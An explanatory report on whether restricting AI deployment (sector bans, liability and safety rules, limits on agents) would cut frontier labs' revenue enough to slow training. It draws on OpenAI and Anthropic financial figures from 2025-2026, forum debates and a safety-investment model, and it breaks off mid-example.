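# Restricting AI deployment to cut the funding of frontier training

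## What is the idea, and who has argued for it?

Restricting AI deployment is an indirect strategy for slowing AI development. Deployment means making an AI model available to customers. A government could limit it by barring AI from some kinds of work or by making sellers pay for the harm their products cause. Either measure would reduce what AI companies earn. Those earnings, and investors' hopes of larger ones, help pay for more capable models, so limiting deployment might also slow development, even if no law restricted development directly.

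Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People who want these labs to go slower mostly want time for safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that "safety progress takes time" and that, at each stage, someone has to make sure the next generation of models will be safe before a lab builds it. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could throttle development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a framework requires governments to agree to limit training. Restricting deployment is an indirect route that appeals to people who doubt governments will agree to this.

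### What the money buys

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and after each batch a program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts the next token better. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

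As a rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, while inference takes roughly $2N$ operations per token. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. One chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need some 1,900 years, so a lab spreads the work over thousands of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, training would cost about $33 million. Writing a 1,000-token answer would take the same chip about one second. (These are round numbers for illustration; the largest runs today are far bigger.) The lab pays for training before the model's first sale, and the amount is the same whether the model finds ten customers or a billion.

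The final training run is only part of what a lab spends on research. Its staff also test ideas on smaller models, use existing models to generate training data, and abandon runs that go wrong. R&D compute is the computing power used for all of this, as opposed to serving customers. Research spending keeps growing because further gains from scale have tended to require multiplying the computing power used. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's total computing capacity, for research and customers together, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025.

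### Four links

The argument runs from a restriction to a slower frontier in four steps, and each has its own weak point.

1. A restriction lowers sales. This fails if customers shift their spending to uses of AI that remain legal.
2. Lower sales, and lower expectations of future sales, make the lab spend less. This fails if somebody else pays, whether a private investor or a state.
3. Lower spending leaves the lab with less R&D compute. This fails if the lab takes chips that used to serve customers and gives them to its researchers.
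4. Less R&D compute slows the growth of capability. This fails if researchers find more efficient methods quickly enough to make up for the missing chips.

Each step in the chain can shrink or amplify the effect of a restriction, and these changes multiply. Suppose a restriction cuts sales by 20%, and each of the three later steps passes on half of the shock that reaches it. Spending then falls by 10%, R&D compute by 5%, and the pace of progress by 2.5%. Most of the effect is lost even though no step blocks it completely. Investors could instead amplify the shock, because they pay for many years of expected growth. If a modest restriction convinced them that stricter ones were coming, it could reduce funding by more than it reduced sales. The effect is also delayed because labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing power, years before they use that power.

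OpenAI describes its business as the same chain, from deployment to revenue to training. "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation," Friar wrote in January 2026. Six months later, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she described the same cycle but listed private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as support for growth. Those other sources could keep funding frontier training even if restrictions on deployment cut revenue.

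### Kinds of restriction, and the reasons for them

A sector ban closes a whole line of work to AI. Illinois, for example, has barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy since 2025. Product safety rules and liability leave the market open but raise the cost of entering it, because sellers must show that a product is safe beforehand or pay for the damage it causes afterwards. The forum post *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* proposes that the US Federal Trade Commission make companies prove that their use of AI meets strict safety criteria. The third kind of restriction limits AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating computers or websites. A legislature might require a person to approve every payment an agent makes, which would remove some of the labor savings customers pay for.

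Lawmakers adopt nearly all such rules for reasons unrelated to frontier training. The Illinois legislature, for example, wanted to protect patients. One commenter on the forum post *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* doubted that AI threatens human survival but still backed rules on deployment, because companies and governments were using algorithms they did not fully understand. The commenter mentioned bias and predictive policing. For someone with these concerns, slower frontier progress is a side effect, and possibly an unwelcome one.

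This difference affects how people draft the rules. A legislature trying to protect patients has no reason to restrict research computing or internal deployment, which is a lab's own use of its models. It will therefore leave both unrestricted, and a lab could use them to continue its research despite lower sales. Someone who wanted to slow frontier training would try to restrict them too, and would then have to defend a much more ambitious law.

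### Grace's essay and a question in the comments

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, publicly raised the wider subject of slowing AI in December 2022. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who expected AI to destroy the world had dismissed slowing it almost without discussion. She defined slowing broadly to include halting some kinds of work until they were safe, moving effort toward less dangerous projects, and making slower progress in general, "as would occur if general funding for AI declined."

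Grace therefore counts a fall in funding as a slowdown, but she did not propose limiting sales to cause one. Her list of possible measures includes persuading funders to stop and reducing the supply of computing power, and has nothing about the market for AI products. Her defense of partial measures does help the case for the strategy. She suspected that her colleagues treated every nonzero force as unlimited, so that any finite economic disincentive looked worthless beside the profits to be made from AI. She thought this was a bad mental habit, and believed that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

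peterhartree (2022) shared Katja Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, under the title *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI*. Within a day, Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, commented that Grace had lumped together very different things. He defined slowing AI as reducing the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He listed more restraint on deployment among various measures, only some of which he would call slowing down.

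A commenter named Seo Sanghyeon replied that restraining deployment would also slow improvement in peak capability, "via reduced funding." Seo asked whether Brundage thought that restraint might not reduce funding, that it might reduce funding without slowing improvement, or that both steps might hold and the argument still fail for some other reason.

Brundage replied on Christmas Day without choosing among the possibilities, though his points fit the first two. He wrote that cheaper computing was an important driver of progress, and that it had come mostly from general advances in semiconductors, from video games, and from AI products well behind the frontier, such as machine translation. Hiring, new algorithms and larger compute budgets were "only somewhat tied" to deploying the most powerful models. He gave the example of DeepMind, which was valuable to Google for things like speech synthesis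 and which Google reportedly saw as a long-term investment that did not need immediate revenue. He added that labs could be much more careful without giving up deployment. In that case restraint would be a small sacrifice for them and would cause little slowdown.

He also said several times that all this might change, and for OpenAI much of it has. The exchange took place less than a month after ChatGPT's release. By Friar's figures, the company's annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. His point about DeepMind has held up better, because its parent company still has other businesses to fund it.

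### Making AI less profitable on purpose

*Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a post written in the spring of 2023, openly advocates what Seo had described. Its stated goal is to "demonetize" AI, so that less profit-seeking investment flows into it and the remaining incentives favor safety. Besides the safety criteria, the post proposes a tax on profits from AI, which could fall on the companies that build models or on any business that uses them. It floats rates from 20% to 80% and above.

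The author acknowledged several of the difficulties. Slower adoption would probably make later advances spread more suddenly. This is a form of what people in the field call an overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up during a restriction and speeds progress when it ends. Races would continue in countries without the tax. Safety researchers at commercial labs would lose their funding along with everyone else, but the author answered that tax revenue could support them, since about 400 researchers at $400,000 a year would cost $160 million, a small sum next to the likely revenue. The post exempts non-profit research and development because its author was less sure that taxing it would do more good than harm. This would let anyone with enough donated or public money continue training.

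Others would limit AI research directly. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a cap and a progressive tax on R&D compute. It proposes taxing deployment only to address the separate problem of mass unemployment.

*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user writing as Norman Borlaug, proposed a cruder plan: deliberate overregulation. Borlaug argued that modern societies are good at creating burdensome rules, such as those on building housing, and that campaigners should push for similar rules on AI. A government committee would have to approve every new deployment of an advanced model, and a publicity campaign about bias and lost jobs would create demand for the committee. Borlaug did not trace how this would affect AI labs' funding. A lab could keep training while it waited for approval,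 so the plan would delay products more than research unless the wait also reduced the lab's funding.

Many of the objections concerned who would slow down. Strict rules would bind the countries where people worried about safety had the most influence, and the responsible companies in those countries would comply most faithfully. If China caught up as a result, American policymakers might speed AI up again. Critics also disliked the pretense, arguing that campaigners who push rules for reasons other than their real ones will lose the public's trust. A year later Borlaug backed away from the post, explaining that it was written at an emotional time, and now preferred safety benchmarks for new systems and, eventually, a falling cap on the compute used in any training run.

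### Waiting for a crash

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, argues for the reverse order, in which AI companies lose funding first and restrictions follow. Writing as Remmelt, he published "An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI" in October 2024 and gave his reasoning in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025). He argued that in a crash, executives who are distracted and short of funds could not fight off a coordinated campaign, journalists would turn on companies they used to admire, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen preferred acting after a crash to waiting for an AI disaster, partly because AI capable of causing a disaster would already be powerful, and its makers might keep their political and financial backing. The rules he had in mind included premarket approval, with each model designed for uses specified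 in advance and independent auditors vetting the safety tests.

The plan depends on a crash. From August 2024, Ellen kept a public forecast of the chance that, by August 2029, AI investment would fall greatly and AI shares would crash, both for at least three months. The forecast is in the comments on Remmelt (2024), *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts, what would you do?*

| Date | Probability | Main reason |
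|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80% or more | Over $600 billion a year of investment for little revenue |
| October 2024 | 90% or more | None stated |
| November 2024 | 80% | The incoming US administration's ties to tech investors |
| February 12, 2025 | 40% | Tech leaders' influence on that administration, which he had underestimated |
| February 27, 2025 | 50% | Canceled Microsoft data center deals; competition from the Chinese lab DeepSeek |
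| March 8, 2025 | 60% | OpenAI's failure to produce a worthy GPT-5; a possible recession |
| March 17, 2025 | 70% | A longer list of factors on both sides |

A forecast about the next four years rose from 40% to 70% in 33 days, probably in response to the news. One of the reasons soon stopped applying, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

Ellen also bet on a narrower claim, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms in Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he would pay Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, $5,000 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was. A crash meant at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, or quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at the chipmaker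 Nvidia. At those stakes, the bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is one in six. Ellen put his chances of winning at about a quarter and later at one in eight, while Abramovitch put them at 4%.

Ellen lost the bet early. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times the threshold, and by February 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $14 billion, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of the bet. By then both companies had also earned enough in 2026 to clear that year's thresholds. Ellen's longer forecast, which stays open until August 2029, concerns investment and share prices. He had always thought a crash there was more plausible than a collapse in subscriptions. Still, customers' spending multiplied in a period when he expected the labs to be running short of money.

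Even a crash might not slow research for long. Karthik Tadepalli, replying to Remmelt in 2025, expected the US government to prop up AI companies if it had to. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, quoted in the comments on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that falling prices for AI computing would hurt investors but help later founders. Cheap chips left over from a bust could also let developers scale up training quickly later.

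Ramzanali (2026) has since proposed preparing for a crash as a matter of ordinary economic policy. *After the AI Crash* sets out reforms for Congress to have ready, beginning with curbs on the financial engineering behind AI investment. According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*, he is concerned about a collapse like that of 2008, and any slowdown in frontier training would be incidental.

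## How much of frontier training do sales pay for?

A fall in sales can shrink a lab's research budget only by the amount that sales contributed to it. In the third quarter of 2026, sales covered about half of OpenAI's costs and nearly all of Anthropic's. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which trains its own models, can pay for AI out of advertising. The same percentage loss of AI sales would therefore hurt some of these companies much more than others.

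### Where the money can come from

A lab's research money goes mainly on R&D compute and staff. Over any period it has four possible sources:

$$\text{R\&D spending} = \text{gross profit} + \text{new capital} + \text{money from other businesses} + \text{cash drawn down}$$

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is largely the cost of inference. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Gross profit also has to cover selling and administration, so only what remains is available for research. New capital comes from investors and lenders, and a lab that saves some of it can draw it down later. In a year when savings grow, this drawdown is negative.

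The equation always balances because it is an accounting identity. If gross profit falls by $1 billion, either R&D spending falls by $1 billion or the other terms make up the difference. Company accounts show the size of the gap, but not which of these will happen. They fit the equation only roughly, because they include some non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares.

### OpenAI: investors pay for the research

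OpenAI is privately held and does not publish its accounts, but the blogger Ed Zitron obtained audited figures for 2024 and 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that the company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $7.5 billion serving customers. That left a gross profit of $5.57 billion and a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% the year before.

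OpenAI's gross profit covered none of the $19.18 billion it spent on R&D, so investors' money paid for all of it. Gross profit equaled 29% of R&D spending, but sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, about $160 million more than gross profit, and administration cost another $1.57 billion.

If a law had shut down all of OpenAI's products at the start of 2025, and the company had also stopped its marketing, it would have had about as much money for research that year as it actually did. Customers' own money paid for hardly any of the research. They supported it mainly by encouraging investors, who were funding a company whose revenue had more than tripled in a year.

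Sales have since covered a larger share of costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, and sales covered 48% of them. In the second quarter, sales covered 40%, with revenue of $6.7 billion and a loss of $10.1 billion.

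"Adjusted" here means that OpenAI leaves out some costs. The largest known omission is $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that included, sales covered about 43% of costs. The loss suggests that OpenAI needs roughly $10 billion from investors or savings every three months, though a loss is not the same as cash spent.

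### Anthropic: customers pay for most of it

Much more is public about Anthropic, which published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter accounts a week later. An S-1 is the prospectus a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the American public.

Those accounts replace the preliminary figures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the preliminary revenue as $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin as 11%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports final figures of $17.0 billion and 15%. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

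According to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on R&D in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Its gross margin was therefore 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The table compares these results with OpenAI's for 2025. Anthropic's "other costs" are its total operating expenses minus the costs of serving customers and R&D.

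| Billions of dollars | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Gross profit | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| Other costs | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Left for R&D | −1.7 | 9.0 |
| R&D | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 0.7 |

Anthropic's sales thus paid for about 93% of its R&D. The company did better in cash terms, with operations bringing in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half. The research firm Sacra puts the surplus for the first nine months at $6.6 billion.

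Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the half was $8.945 billion, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn is therefore wrong to describe the whole $9.7 billion R&D figure as computing and infrastructure for research. Some of it must be salaries and other costs. Even if the cost of serving customers were all compute, it would account for only 27% of the $8.945 billion, leaving at least $6.5 billion for research, internal deployment and whatever else Anthropic runs on its chips.

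OpenAI's split in 2025 was less lopsided. It paid Microsoft, its main supplier, $10.6 billion recorded as R&D and $6.0 billion for serving customers.

Anthropic's position is very new. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. It was then funding its training the way OpenAI does. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents, though the expensive short-term rentals pushed this back up to 58 cents in the third.

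Because customers now pay most of the bills, Anthropic has hardly touched its investors' money. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. Most of the money was recent, with $110.8 billion of financing arriving in the first half of 2026 alone. (The company's reported net losses are enormous, $80.7 billion for the same half, but nearly all of that is an accounting effect. Anthropic owed investors notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, so did the debt.)

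### A difference in counting

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Anthropic includes these sales in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as Dina notes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud platform and the platform keeps $25. Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and count the platform's $25 as a cost, while OpenAI would report $75 in revenue. Both would end up with $75, so the choice of method does not affect profit, but it makes Anthropic look somewhat larger and makes the companies' ratios of sales to costs hard to compare exactly.

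If Anthropic books the platform's cut as a selling expense and not as a cost of serving customers, its 85% gross margin overstates what it keeps from each sale, and it would lose less than that when a sale disappears. OpenAI's 43% describes 2025, before the company released new models and cut prices aggressively. The calculations below use both figures for lack of better ones.

### Alphabet and Meta: advertising pays

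For a conglomerate, the third term of the equation dominates. Alphabet reported about $165 billion of cash from operations for 2025 and about $91 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and their chips). Meta reported about $116 billion and $72 billion. After capital expenditure, Alphabet had about $73 billion left, more than twice OpenAI's total costs for the year.

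These sums cover more than frontier training. Alphabet's data centers also run its search engine, YouTube and a cloud business that rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic. But these other businesses make the conglomerates harder to restrain through limits on AI deployment, because a data center built for advertising or cloud customers can also train a model. If every buyer of Google's Gemini models canceled, Alphabet could keep funding its training from search advertising for as long as its management chose.

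However, both companies planned much higher capital expenditure for 2026, and by June Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A company seeking that much outside money has to care what investors think of AI, however much it earns from advertising.

The conglomerates also earn money from the independent labs. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. If restrictions made Anthropic poorer, its suppliers would eventually lose business too, though contracts would delay the loss by years. A law that covered the AI inside Alphabet's or Meta's search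 and advertising products would directly reduce the income that pays for everything else they do.

### Losing a fifth of sales

If a restriction took away 20% of OpenAI's sales, the company would lose $2 billion of revenue a quarter, based on third-quarter figures. But it would no longer have to serve those customers, which costs 57 cents of each dollar of sales at a gross margin of 43%. OpenAI would therefore save about $1.1 billion and lose about $0.9 billion in cash each quarter.

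If Anthropic lost 20% of its sales, its revenue would fall by $3.4 billion. At a gross margin of 85%, it would save $0.5 billion by not serving those customers, for a net loss of $2.9 billion.

| Billions of dollars per quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Revenue lost | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Cost of serving customers saved | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Cash lost | 0.9 | 2.9 |
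| Adjusted costs before the loss | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Cash lost as a share of those costs | 4% | 20% |

The same restriction therefore leaves Anthropic with a budget shortfall about five times as large as OpenAI's, relative to spending. Anthropic is more exposed because its business is better. If each company covered the whole loss by cutting R&D, and R&D still made up the same share of costs as in the table of accounts above, OpenAI would have to cut R&D by about 6% and Anthropic by around 30%.

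Neither company would have to do that right away. Anthropic's operations produced about $2.7 billion of cash in the third quarter, so it would roughly break even after losing $2.9 billion. It also had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, counting an unused credit line, and a loss of $2.9 billion a quarter is 2% of that. Anthropic's managers could carry on with the research they had planned, unless they took the lost sales as a sign of worse to come.

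OpenAI's operating loss would grow from $10.9 billion a quarter to about $11.8 billion, an increase of 8%. The increase is small, but OpenAI already needs outside money to get through the year. At the end of 2025 it had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash, and that cash would have covered only two or three quarters at its 2026 rate of loss. Whether it can carry on depends on its investors, who may cut their funding by much more than 8% in response to a new law.

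Both companies have also been growing so fast that a restriction that cut sales by a fifth once, without slowing later growth, would have set either one back by less than three months. With 20% off, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been $8 billion, above the $6.7 billion of the quarter before. Anthropic's would have been $13.6 billion, up from $11.6 billion.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

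The example assumed that a lab stops paying for inference when its customers leave. That is often untrue. Some of Anthropic's long-term compute commitments have minimum-purchase or take-or-pay terms, which can oblige it to pay even for capacity it does not use. If all of the serving capacity were like this, OpenAI would lose the full $2 billion a quarter and Anthropic the full $3.4 billion. (They would still have the chips, and could give them to their researchers.)

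Fixed bills magnify a fall in sales. Let $R$ be a lab's revenue, $m$ the fraction of each sale that it keeps after costs that vanish when the customer does, and $C$ its fixed bills. Its free cash, the money left over after paying them, is

$$F = mR - C.$$

If sales fall by a fraction $x$, free cash falls by $xmR$. As a proportion of what it was, that is

$$\frac{\Delta F}{F} = -x \cdot \frac{mR}{mR - C}.$$

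When fixed bills are close to revenue, the denominator is small and the multiplier is large.

If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, a year of revenue would not quite cover its committed payments. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company owes $69.8 billion under its commitments in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion.

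Anthropic's costs other than compute, excluding stock pay and donations, were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. Suppose revenue over the next 12 months reaches $100 billion, committed payments are $70 billion and other costs are $18 billion, and neither can shrink ($m = 1$). Anthropic then ends the year with $12 billion of free cash. If sales are 20% lower, it ends the year $8 billion short, a loss of 167% of the free cash. Only the revenue figure is a guess, and it is not outlandish for a company whose sales grew 47% in a single quarter.

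Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than the company has. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, and much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that the company has been offering lower prices to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than a sixth of the payments it has committed to make in one year.

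Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total compute expense of $9.9 billion. After a 20% loss of sales, it could decline to renew those rentals as they end, which would save more than enough to cover the shortfall. But short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, so Anthropic plans to replace it with Anthropic Direct, a program of dedicated data centers on long leases. The more capacity it replaces, the less it will be able to cut spending when sales fall.

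Anthropic's long-term commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Earlier totals were lower because Anthropic had not yet given a single sum and kept signing contracts. Mowshowitz's summary of the October filing, for example, gives roughly $800 billion. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts worth $213.8 billion either allow Anthropic to terminate them or begin only once certain conditions are met. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price.

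After the first year, the payments due through 2030 average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them, and warned investors that its growth might stop. A restriction on future growth would therefore hurt Anthropic far more than losing existing customers.

Suppose new rules held Anthropic's revenue at $68 billion a year from October 2026, with other costs at $18 billion a year and the committed payments after the first year spread evenly. The company would fall about $20 billion short in the first year and about $66 billion short in each year after that. The $146.6 billion it had in September would run out during 2029. The share offering it planned for November 2026, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion at the prices in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1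 Registration Statement* (2026), would delay that until about the middle of 2030. Terminating contracts would delay it further, but Anthropic would lose computing power it had meant to use for later models.

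## Which restrictions would cut sales most?

A frontier lab could lose roughly a sixth to a third of its sales if rules limited AI agents, and a similar share if it had to wait for approval before selling each new model. The sector bans that legislatures have passed put about 1% of sales at risk, and probably much less. They prohibit uses such as therapy, which earn the labs little, but still allow AI to write software, a large source of sales.

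### What customers pay for

OpenAI now earns about half its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave that split in November and said business sales had doubled in a quarter while consumer sales grew 20%. Given the company's total revenue, those growth rates imply that business sales rose from about $2.4 billion to $4.9 billion, and consumer sales from about $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion. Businesses supplied roughly three quarters of the growth. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products, and said these were starting to bring virtual assistants such as Dots, OpenAI's agent platform, into businesses.

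Most of the consumer half comes from subscriptions. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, about 8.5% of its weekly users, according to 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. They paid around $18 a month on average. OpenAI introduced advertising in February, which Landymore (2026) describes as a broken promise in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. In August, advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2.5% of revenue.

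Anthropic depends far more on businesses. Kahn puts their usage fees at about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In April, more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

| | OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 49% | 80% (usage fees only) |
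| Consumer subscriptions | 48% | up to 20% |
| Advertising | 2.5% | none |

Neither company publishes its revenue from coding. PitchBook (2026) puts annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion in early 2026. That was 18% of the company's total of about $14 billion, but it excludes revenue from coding tools other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 gives a better idea of coding's total share. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 44% of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to its models.

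Office work that involves no code still brings in little revenue by comparison. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Anthropic's enterprise product without coding, according to the company's prospectus (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That revenue may not stay small. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates office applications, and customers have adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its release.

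How much revenue a restriction cuts also depends on how customers pay. When a customer pays by use, the developer loses a sale each time the law prevents a use. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT for twenty things still pays the same $18 if the law bans one of them, so OpenAI loses money only if she cancels. The same ban would therefore tend to cost Anthropic more, because it relies more on customers who pay by use.

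### Sector bans

The Illinois ban on AI therapy, one of the strictest sector bans in force, carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Nevada passed a similar law in 2025.

Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than a million conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. If spending is proportional to messages, this kind of use brings in about 0.9% of OpenAI's revenue worldwide. Illinois has less than 4% of the American population, so even if all of OpenAI's customers were American, the state's share of that revenue would be about $3 million a quarter. The true loss must be smaller, because a general-purpose chatbot that does not present itself as a therapist can still discuss a user's divorce.

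Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are the other popular target. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to take measures to keep sexual material from them. Operators can comply without losing many customers. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

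If a court read that bill so broadly that OpenAI had to shut out every American aged 13 to 17, the ban would cover about 21 million people. If all of them used ChatGPT and paid for it as often as its other users do, OpenAI would lose roughly $390 million a year, or 1% of its revenue. Specialist companion companies would suffer much more, but they do not train frontier models.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses. Since February 2025 it has prohibited a few, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work, which were never important products for frontier labs. The Act's high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, remain legal, but sellers will have to test and document their systems and provide for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products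 such as medical devices. If Europe supplied a fifth of a lab's sales and high-risk uses made up a tenth of those (both figures are guesses), the rules would affect 2% of the lab's sales, raising their cost without ending them.

Politics helps explain why the shares are so small. Therapists, doctors and lawyers have licenses, professional associations and experience keeping outsiders out of their work. Parents have legislators' sympathy. Programmers, by contrast, have no license to defend, and many of their employers are eager to buy AI tools.

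### Product safety rules

Safety rules can cover every use of AI at once, including coding. They cut sales by making AI more expensive to sell or making customers wait for it.

Strict liability makes a seller pay for the damage a defective product causes, even if the seller was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI, for products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a bank whose coding agent deletes its records would have to rely on its contract with the seller. The directive therefore puts more pressure on consumer products than on the business sales that matter most to Anthropic. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective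 design under federal law.

If insurers are willing to cover an uncertain liability, a lab can pay a regular premium and add that cost to its price. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude damage from generative AI. A hospital that cannot insure itself against an AI system's mistakes may decide not to buy the system, even though no law forbids the purchase.

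*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how such rules affect an AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The AI lowers each firm's production costs but sometimes causes accidents, which the firm must pay for. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The provider and the firm can both pay for safety training that makes accidents rarer, and they bargain over the provider's fee.

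Leave aside the provider's own safety training. A firm that buys $k$ units of safety data then faces a total cost of

$$\frac{Ab}{k^{\beta}} + \lambda k.$$

The first term is the expected loss from accidents, where $Ab$ sets its size and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls as data accumulates. The second is the price of the data, at $\lambda$ per unit. The total is lowest at

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta A b}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

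With the invented values $\beta = 1$, $Ab = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$, in dollars, the firm buys 100 units of data for $100 and loses $100 to accidents. If the AI saves it $300 in production costs, $100 is left for the firm and the provider to divide.

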